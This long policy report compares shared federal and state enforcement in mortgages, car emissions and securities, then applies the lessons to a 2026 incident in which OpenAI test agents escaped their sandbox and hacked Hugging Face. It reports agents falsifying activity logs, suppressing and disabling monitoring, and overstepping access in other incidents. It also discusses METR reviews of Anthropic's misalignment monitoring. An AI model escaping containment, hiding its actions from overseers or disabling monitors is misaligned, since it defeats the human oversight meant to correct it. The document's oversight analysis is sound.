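Under the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois attorney general could still sue a company that refused to hire a compliance auditor. A 60-day delay could cost the company up to $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of the current Illinois law. However, if the company hired an auditor who met the federal requirements but did a superficial job, Illinois could not order a second audit.

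## What has shared federal and state enforcement done in other fields?

Federal and state officials have long shared power over national companies in mortgage lending, car emissions and securities. In mortgage lending, a federal agency displaced stricter state laws in 2004, and economists later tried to measure the harm this caused. States kept more of their powers over car emissions and securities, and used them against Volkswagen and the largest Wall Street banks.

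### Mortgages: a federal agency displaces state law

Banks in the United States can operate under a state or federal charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, supervises banks with a federal charter, which are called national banks. National banks once also had to follow many of the laws of the states where they lent money.

North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and about 30 states had similar laws by the end of 2007. The laws restricted risky features such as prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a loan early) and balloon payments (very large final instalments). Some also required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. A 1994 federal law set similar limits, but only for loans so expensive that lenders made almost none of them.

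In February 2004, the OCC exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage credit. It also barred state officials from suing national banks, even under the state laws that still applied to them. Hawke (2004), then Comptroller, told the Senate that the new rules were "not dramatic departures" from earlier decisions on preemption. But the OCC now controlled both the content of the rules and most of their enforcement.

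### Did the loans get worse?

Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, studied about 1.1 million mortgages from 2002 to 2006, mostly to riskier borrowers. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. To estimate how national banks' loans would have performed without the exemption from state law, they used loans from independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey it. They also adjusted for differences in credit scores, house prices and local unemployment.

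Their result for fixed-rate refinancing loans, which replace an existing mortgage, works as follows:

1. Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35% lower in states with strong lending laws than in other states.
2. For loans from 2005 and 2006, the odds were only 21% lower. The relative odds had therefore risen by 20% (0.786 ÷ 0.653 = 1.20).
3. On the same scale, independent companies in the states with strong laws barely changed, moving from 1.001 to 1.003.
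4. Dividing the banks' change by the independent companies' change still leaves an increase of 20%, which the researchers attribute to the exemption.

The other kinds of loan did not follow this pattern.

| Type of loan | Estimated effect on the odds of default, 2004 loans | Estimated effect, 2005–06 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Refinancing, fixed rate | +20% | +20% |
| Refinancing, adjustable rate | +1% | 0% |
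| Home purchase, fixed rate | +2% | −10% |
| Home purchase, adjustable rate | −23% | −31% |

The clear increase is in a category that made up only about 17% of the sample. Ding and colleagues point out that state laws were usually weaker for home purchases, so the exemption changed less there. That could explain an effect near zero, but not a 31% fall. The independent companies' purchase loans got much worse in these years, which suggests those loans were an imperfect guide to what would have happened at the banks.

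The sample also left out loans that had ended before December 2006, including the earliest foreclosures, and loans that lenders kept instead of selling to investors. The abstract of the published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), describes the results as most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 report had found almost no effect. The 20% figure is therefore evidence of some harm, but not a reliable measure of its size. Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, notes that a Columbia Law School program on state attorneys general funded the 2010 study.

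Di Maggio and Kermani (2015), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, studied the same event and also found riskier lending. They compared counties where national banks had large and small market shares, and estimate that the exemption raised annual lending by 11–15% in the most exposed counties. Defaults there were about 30% lower during the boom, probably because struggling borrowers could get new loans, and rose by a similar amount in the bust. An official who checked default rates in 2005 would have concluded that the exemption was working well.

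The exemption also seems to have affected lenders it did not cover. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) found that national banks used prepayment penalties more after 2004. Where national banks were strong, their competitors responded with other risky features that state law still allowed, such as interest-only payments. If the exemption made the independent companies' loans worse too, Ding and colleagues' comparison would understate the harm.

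### Did preemption cause the mortgage crisis?

The OCC denied this. In his testimony to the commission investigating the financial crisis, *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010), the Comptroller blamed weak lending standards throughout the market. National banks and their subsidiaries made only 10.6% of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) between 2005 and 2007. Several large banking groups also did most of their subprime lending through companies that were still subject to state law, which suggests they weren't trying to escape it.

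The National Consumer Law Center (2011), which represents low-income consumers, put the share at 32% for 2006. That figure includes not only national banks but also federal savings institutions, which another agency had exempted from state law in 1996. The OCC's *Activities of National Banks Related to Subprime Lending* (2010) criticizes an earlier version of this estimate for misclassifying a lender and calculates a corrected share of 26%. Adding federal savings institutions to national banks in the OCC's own data gives about 22%.

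By any of these counts, most subprime loans came from lenders that states were free to regulate. In a reply to Eliot Spitzer, then New York's governor, the OCC (2008) argued that the states should have been stricter with those lenders. The studies could still be right, because the exemption could have made national banks' loans worse without causing the whole crisis. But the crisis also shows that states can have legal authority and still fail to prevent a disaster.

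The mortgage studies are also an imperfect guide to AI. Researchers could compare a million loans across dozens of states, and they learned within a few years which loans had failed. Frontier AI laws cover a handful of developers and are meant to prevent events that may never happen, so researchers won't be able to measure the effect of preempting those laws in the same way.

### A right to sue without a right to look

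In 2005, Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, asked several national banks for lending records to see whether they had broken state anti-discrimination laws. The OCC and a banking trade group persuaded a federal court to stop him. In June 2009, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association*, named after Spitzer's successor, that the OCC had exceeded its authority.

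The OCC accepted that some state laws still applied to national banks, but claimed that states could not enforce them. In a majority opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court held that a state can sue a national bank under a valid state law. But only the OCC can inspect the bank's books as its supervisor, and the attorney general could not subpoena records on his own authority.

Before a state can use the court's procedures to get the bank's documents, it has to gather enough evidence to file a case that a judge won't dismiss, which is difficult. Scalia considered this a useful protection against "fishing expeditions." Under a similar rule for AI, an attorney general who suspected a hidden incident would have to get the first evidence from an employee, a journalist or a published finding.

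The litigation took about four years. By the time New York won the right to sue, the mortgage boom had ended and the financial crisis had begun.

### The powers that Congress gave back

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 reversed part of the OCC's policy and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Goodwin's *OCC Sends Letter on Dodd-Frank Preemption to Senator Carper* (2011) explains that, under the new test, federal law displaces state consumer finance laws if they prevent or significantly interfere with a national bank's use of its powers. Subsidiaries of national banks must again obey state law, according to American Banker's *OCC's Walsh Gets It Wrong on Preemption*. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* notes that the OCC nevertheless kept a broad view of preemption.

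Dodd-Frank also lets state attorneys general enforce federal law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, they can sue most financial companies for violating the consumer protection part of the act or the CFPB's regulations. Against a national bank, however, they can enforce only the regulations. They cannot use the act's general ban on unfair practices, so they depend on the CFPB to write a regulation covering a harmful practice before they can sue a national bank over it under the act.

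A state must normally send the CFPB its complaint before suing. The CFPB can then join the case, move it to federal court and appeal the result, but this part of the act does not let it stop the state's case by filing its own. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a federal suit would stop a state's suit over the same violation.

A state can sue under its own law even after a federal agency drops its case, as happened with Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks. The CFPB had sued Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, and three of the banks over fraud on the network. The CFPB permanently dropped the case in March 2025, after President Trump had replaced the agency's leadership. That August, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the operator under state law, accusing it of leaving out critical safety features (Fortune (2025)).

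A senior CFPB official told reporters that the bureau would not "second-guess" states that took up such cases (WTOP's *New York's $1 Billion Lawsuit Against Zelle* (2025)). On July 20, 2026, a New York judge let most of James's case go ahead. The judge has not decided whether the company broke the law, and James used many of the same factual allegations as the CFPB (Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026)). A state could therefore continue where the federal agency had stopped, partly because the agency had already made its allegations public.

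### Volkswagen: outsiders find the evidence

The Volkswagen case began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. They fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in a laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

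The cars contained software that recognized the standard laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while the test was running. Having two regulators had not helped, because federal and California regulators had both relied on that kind of test. This was a common-mode error of the kind Sagan described. The road tests exposed it because they measured the cars differently.

The regulators then followed up:

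1. California's board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain the results. The company blamed technical problems and began recalling cars in December 2014 to update their software.
2. California tested the repaired cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. It shared its results with the EPA.
3. Both agencies refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company gave a proper explanation.
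4. Volkswagen admitted the deception to the regulators on September 3, 2015. The EPA publicly accused it of breaking the law on September 18, in a notice covering about 482,000 cars.

California could do this because it had its own laboratory, engineers and approval process. It did not have to accept Volkswagen's claim that the recall had worked. The threat to keep new models off the market also gave the company a reason to confess before any court had ruled.

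In June 2016, Volkswagen reached a settlement with the federal government, California and car owners, agreeing to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars, reduce pollution and promote electric vehicles. It also agreed to pay more than 40 states about $600 million over consumer protection claims. In January 2017, it agreed to plead guilty to federal crimes and pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

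Other states had less success with environmental claims. Ten states that had adopted California's emissions rules obtained about $157 million in 2017, but Alabama's supreme court threw out the state's suit as preempted by federal law. In 2020, years after Volkswagen had confessed, a federal appeals court took a different view. It let one county in Florida and one in Utah sue over changes the company had made to cars after selling them. It barred claims about the original software in new cars.

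### California's waiver, and how federal officials can remove it

The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles. But California regulated car pollution before the federal government did, so the act requires the EPA to waive the ban for California unless the state fails certain tests. For example, California's standards must be at least as protective overall as the federal ones, and the state must need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions." Other states can copy California's standards but cannot write different ones, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

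A similar arrangement for AI would let one state go beyond the federal minimum and let others copy it. Developers would not face 50 different laws, and Congress would not have to rely entirely on federal officials to notice new risks. But the state's power would depend on a federal agency's permission. The first Trump administration withdrew part of a California waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

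In 2025 Congress went further and overturned three California waivers, including one for a plan to end most sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority of the Senate overturn recent agency rules without a filibuster. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that such waivers were not rules under that act, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The Senate voted 51–44 to overturn the waiver for cars anyway, and President Trump signed all three resolutions on June 12.

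California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the procedure. Unless a court sets the resolutions aside, California cannot enforce the standards those waivers covered, and the EPA cannot approve substantially similar waivers without a new law. The resolutions did not cancel California's older waivers or close its laboratory, so the state kept much of what it had used against Volkswagen.

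### Stock analysts: a state subpoena starts a national case

In 2001, New York Attorney General Eliot Spitzer began investigating whether banks' stock analysts were misleading investors. The analysts were supposed to give honest opinions about companies, but the banks earned large fees from those companies for arranging share sales. Spitzer used the Martin Act, a 1921 New York law that lets the attorney general demand documents before filing a case. Civil claims under the act also do not require proof of intent to deceive.

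In April 2002, Spitzer released emails he had obtained from Merrill Lynch, in which its star internet analyst, Henry Blodget, privately disparaged stocks that the firm recommended to the public. Merrill agreed the next month to pay $100 million without admitting wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), industry regulators and other states joined a wider investigation. The states divided some of the work. Massachusetts, for example, investigated Credit Suisse First Boston.

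In April 2003, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, separate their analysts from their investment bankers, and fund independent research that customers could compare with the firms' own. Spitzer had started the case, but the SEC's participation helped turn the settlement into a common set of rules for the industry, which one state would have struggled to supervise alone.

Congress had left room for this seven years earlier. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 stopped states from reviewing many nationally traded securities before they were sold, and limited the financial and record-keeping rules that states could impose on brokers. But it let states continue to investigate and sue over fraud, so a company could sell shares nationwide under one main set of rules but still face state prosecutors if it lied about the shares.

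An AI law could make the same distinction by letting Congress set the rules for safety frameworks while states keep the power to investigate false statements about them. The June draft of the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both leave general fraud laws in place. But for states to use those laws as Spitzer did, the law would also have to protect their power to demand documents before filing a lawsuit.

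Such a broad power can be misused. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations During Second Trump Administration* (2026) reports that New York has used the Martin Act to investigate matters from climate disclosures to cryptocurrency and has extended the deadline for bringing cases under it. Spitzer found strong evidence of deception, but an official like Missouri's Bailey could use a similar law to demand years of internal emails because a chatbot had criticized a president.

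### Which AI enforcers have what these cases needed?

The Volkswagen and analyst cases succeeded because officials had the legal authority to act, a way to get evidence, staff who could understand it, and a remedy the companies feared. Different organizations could supply these. In the Volkswagen case, West Virginia's engineers found the first evidence, California tested the company's excuse, and federal prosecutors obtained the guilty plea.

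In AI, these resources are also spread across several offices.

| Office | Legal authority | Evidence | Technical staff | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | SB 53 and consumer law | Published frameworks; incident reports go to Cal OES | Small but growing | Up to $1 million per SB 53 violation |
| Illinois attorney general, from 2027 | SB 315 and consumer law | Direct incident reports; redacted audits later | Untested | Up to $3 million for later violations |
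| New York attorney general, from 2027 | RAISE Act and consumer law | Incident reports go to the state's AI office | Untested | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| FTC | Consumer law | Subpoenas | Not specialized in frontier safety | Court orders and settlements |
| CAISI | None over companies | Voluntary access to models | Strongest of these offices | None |
| Commerce Secretary | Export control law, with disputed limits | CAISI's assessments | Can use CAISI's | Can restrict access to a model |

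No office is strong in every area. If Commerce and CAISI keep their findings secret, the states cannot easily combine their own legal authority with federal expertise.

Outsiders can test an AI model that is on sale, much as the engineers tested Volkswagen's cars. But they cannot buy access to models that a developer uses only internally, and some of the most serious risks may appear first in those models. AB 1 would address this by putting state-assigned evaluators inside companies. Its emergency orders would give California leverage similar to what it had when it refused to approve Volkswagen's new cars. The state would still need its own engineers and computing power to check whether a developer's fix had worked.

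## How did federal and state officials respond to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI switched off some of its models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. They were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. The intrusion is the closest thing so far to a real test of how several enforcers handle the same AI incident.

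### Who learned what, and from whom

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, stopped it and reported it to the FBI. On July 16 it announced that an attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days after the event. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

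State officials therefore began with what the two companies had chosen to publish. In late August they got a more independent account from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 700 agents had joined the attack, and some had falsified parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards and its response had worked. An enforcer would need to know both to decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

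### Why OpenAI did not have to tell California

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the California office that receives incident reports, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Three of the four parts of the law's definition clearly support him, because they require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody has reported any.

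The fourth part, on models that deceive their developers, is less clear. Falsifying activity logs looks like this kind of deception, but investigators published that finding after Snow testified.

The fourth part also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. KQED interprets this exception as covering OpenAI's test. California could argue that it does not, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the deception had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

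A later discovery may fit the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not help the company.

A reporting duty would not have made OpenAI announce the Hugging Face attack any sooner. SB 53 allows 15 days to report, so even if that period had started on July 16, the deadline would have been ten days after OpenAI's public announcement. The lack of a reporting duty matters more for incidents that companies did not announce. In May, for example, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and the public learned of it from Reuters in September.

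Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the July attack. The bill would have required annual audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener has an interest in being proved right, and was running for Congress when he said this. But an auditor with broad access could at least have asked about the warning signs in May, which OpenAI excluded from METR and Redwood's investigation.

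### Who acted, and under what law

The gap in SB 53 did not stop other officials from investigating, because they relied mostly on older and more general powers.

| Date | Who acted | Step | Legal basis | Could it compel OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | 15 Republican attorneys general | Letter demanding that OpenAI preserve evidence | Mainly state consumer and privacy laws | No, but destroying evidence could bring penalties in a later lawsuit |
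| August 20 | Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena | State law on deceptive trade practices | Yes, for documents |
| September 10 | Senator Josh Hawley | Written questions | Congress's power to investigate | Not through a letter alone |
| Late September | California's attorney general | Subpoena | State investigative powers | Yes, for documents |
| October | FTC | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Federal consumer protection law | Yes, for documents |
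| November 16 | California's attorney general | Lawsuit | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws | Yes, if a judge agrees |

### The Republican attorneys general

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the August 3 letter. The other signatories came from Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas and Utah, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. None of these states has a frontier AI law, and legislators in several of them had narrowed or abandoned AI bills earlier in the year, but their attorneys general did not need a new law to act.

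The letter told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could run them safely. The last demand covered only tests that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, so OpenAI could have met it without halting its other research.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further and subpoenaed documents. His office said the aim was to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The subpoena had 16 requests, six of them copied almost word for word from the joint letter (The Next Web, *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*). Marshall also wanted records of every other time an OpenAI model had broken into a computer system, which could reveal incidents the company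 had not announced.

The letter also requested the name of everyone at OpenAI who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Those people may know which warnings the company ignored. But employees who raised concerns in private may not want their names in a government file, and others may be less willing to raise concerns in future. The request is therefore in some tension with the letter's demand that OpenAI protect whistleblowers.

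Marshall's legal position is also vulnerable because none of his requests mentions Alabama residents or conduct aimed at the state. OpenAI could argue that he was using a local consumer law to supervise research elsewhere. The company had until September 14 to respond.

### What federal officials did

Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. On July 23, the FBI declined to comment on the case (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

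A criminal case would be difficult. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission, but OpenAI's staff did not tell the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not pursue such a charge under the current law (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

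Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes in cybersecurity and AI, argues that the law could still reach later incidents, because a company can plead ignorance only the first time its agents carry out such an intrusion. If that is right, a record of earlier incidents would be valuable evidence, but a company would have a stronger reason to keep it from officials.

The White House seems to have relied on cooperation. *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* (Park, 2026) reports that OpenAI took part in a meeting on voluntary testing under the White House framework on August 3, the day of the attorneys general's letter. This is weak evidence, because the article appears to be machine-written and lists 16 states but gives the total as 15.

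Senators from both parties pressed OpenAI. On September 10, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information for assessing its models (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026)). Hawley asked 16 questions and set an October 1 deadline, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026). Congress can embarrass OpenAI and write a better law, but it cannot fine the company for the intrusion.

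The FTC's October subpoenas were the most forceful federal step. They came about six weeks after Alabama's, although the FTC has a national mandate and far more experience with technology companies.

### Bonta's agreement with OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, after the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments. One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report).

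Under the agreement, Bonta might be able to enforce a promise OpenAI made to him without showing that the company had deceived consumers, an option the 15 Republicans lack. The agreement could also make him hesitate, because if the committee had failed to do its job, people would ask why he had accepted it as a safeguard.

California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

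California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI sent him mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organizations, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office.

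OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell how many of these incidents were serious, but the number alone lets Bonta present the Hugging Face attack as part of a pattern.

### The lawsuit

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta was then the only official in the country who could enforce a frontier AI law, but he based his first big case over this kind of incident on older laws.

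His first main claim is that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring while it knew its safeguards were inadequate. His second is that its testing endangers the public enough to count as a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms or threatens a whole community.

Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate a similar question. If the case goes ahead, Bonta can demand internal documents from OpenAI and question its employees under oath.

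He also describes several other incidents in which agents allegedly took data from Australian government websites, gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, and accessed records containing the names, birth dates and addresses of other organizations' employees (Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, but other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's statements true. Bonta could address the complaint by investigating the other companies too.

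The nuisance claim may be harder to win. Under California law, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the known victims of OpenAI's agents are mostly organizations. Bonta will probably emphasize the risk to everyone who depends on connected computers. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before, as in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where an appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous.

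### What California could win

Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he is challenging. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Much depends on what counts as one violation:

- If each of 80 incidents counted once, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe at most $400,000 together (80 × $2,500 × 2). This is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.
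- If each of a million misled customers counted once, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each entity.

The court order would probably do more for safety than the money. A judge could require better monitoring during dangerous tests, or outside checks on OpenAI's safeguards, neither of which SB 53 requires. But because judges are not AI specialists, California would have to propose precise requirements and find people who could check whether OpenAI had met them.

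Bonta filed the suit almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, and the court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. Any improvements OpenAI has made to its safeguards since July have therefore been voluntary, though the investigations may have partly prompted them. A separate lawsuit reported in September also asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, but OpenAI called it meritless (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

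### Newsom's order and the proposed safety pact

The intrusion also led to proposals for new rules. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The order also asked experts to recommend changes to SB 53, which only the legislature can make.

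Another attack like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported until California strengthens the law, as OpenAI has asked and AB 1 proposes. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and his successor could abandon the plans he ordered.

On September 4, the legislators behind the three state frontier laws (Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois) asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, with outside organizations checking that companies complied (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They said the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

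The lawmakers who wrote three enforceable safety laws thought they also needed to ask for a voluntary pact, which could help with a problem that state laws do not solve. A company that slows down for safety reasons may lose ground to its competitors, so it has more reason to slow down if they do too. But no official could enforce the pact directly, and an agreement between competitors to delay their products might break antitrust law.

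### What if Hugging Face had missed the attack?

A Democratic attorney general and 15 Republican ones pursued the same company over the Hugging Face intrusion within weeks of each other, and none of them needed permission from the White House. They did not all wait for someone else to act, which had been a worry about shared enforcement, perhaps because a dramatic attack by a famous company's AI was an attractive case for an elected official.

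More than a dozen enforcers depended on Hugging Face's security team to notice the intrusion. OpenAI says it learned about the attack from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed it, Cal OES would not have received a report, because in its view the law did not require one. The attorneys general would not have known to write to OpenAI about the attack, and the FBI would not have received a complaint from the victim.

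Even after the attack was discovered, officials relied on OpenAI to disclose that its models were behind it and to give investigators access. OpenAI also says it notified other organizations that its agents had affected. These disclosures helped the public but gave Alabama and California material to use against the company. Another developer that finds a similar problem may therefore decide to say nothing. A clear duty to report loss-of-control incidents, with penalties for hiding them, would make silence riskier.

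## Can several enforcers act on the same published findings?

The state officials who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion applied different laws to largely the same public facts, and did not need a federal agency to supply those facts. A more deliberate version would separate fact-finding from enforcement. One or more expert bodies would establish what a model can do, or what happened in an incident, and publish their findings. Each federal or state enforcer would then decide whether the developer had broken the law it enforces. A federal official who favored the developer could still decline to sue, but could not stop other enforcers from learning that there might be a case.

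Aviation has worked roughly this way for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and publishes what it finds, but it cannot fine an airline. The Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to do that. In 1974 Congress passed a law separating the NTSB from the Transportation Department, partly because investigators sometimes have to criticize the regulators.

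### Who can read what today

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. Several kinds of evidence already exist, but most enforcers can read only part of it.

| Evidence | Who has the full version | What other enforcers can read |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports on new models | The developer | The published version, with any redactions |
| California incident reports | Cal OES and the developer | A yearly anonymized summary, from 2027 |
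| California summaries of risks from internal use | Cal OES and the developer | Nothing, unless someone shares them |
| Illinois audit reports, from 2028 | The developer and its auditor | A summary and a redacted copy |
| CAISI's model tests | CAISI, and the developer if CAISI shares the results | Whatever CAISI releases |
| Outside reviews, such as METR's | The reviewer and the developer | The published review, with any redactions |

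SB 53 lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must normally describe and justify each redaction, and must keep the original text for five years, so an attorney general who later becomes suspicious can still subpoena the missing passages.

Incident reports are much harder to get. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal where developers and the public file them. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. Cal OES and the state attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies," a phrase that probably means California's own agencies. The law expressly allows California to send a report to the FTC, but does not mention New York's attorney general.

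The yearly summaries will not fill this gap. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train frontier models, so a detailed summary could reveal which one had the incident, and Cal OES may have to keep it vague. An incident in February might also not appear until the following year's summary, long after another state could have used the information.

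### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best test so far of how much an outside body can tell other enforcers. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has checked parts of several.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the company's August report. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication but did neither.

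The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version. An attorney general who read only the public report would have had too favorable a view of the monitoring. The review corrects that impression but does not reveal the examples, so a state would have to get them from Anthropic.

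Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced in October that a METR team was getting much better access, similar to that of the company's own employees. METR's resulting study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

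METR therefore learned much more from the better access than the public did. A state attorney general can learn from METR's table what kind of document to ask for, but usually not what the document contains.

In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it also put its central estimate just below two, but added that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of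 the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

A California prosecutor could ask whether the public wording broke SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could reply that it published its best estimate in good faith and thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. I expect that defense would succeed. But because METR published the disagreement, Attorney General Bonta does not have to take Anthropic's word or wait for a federal agency to raise the question.

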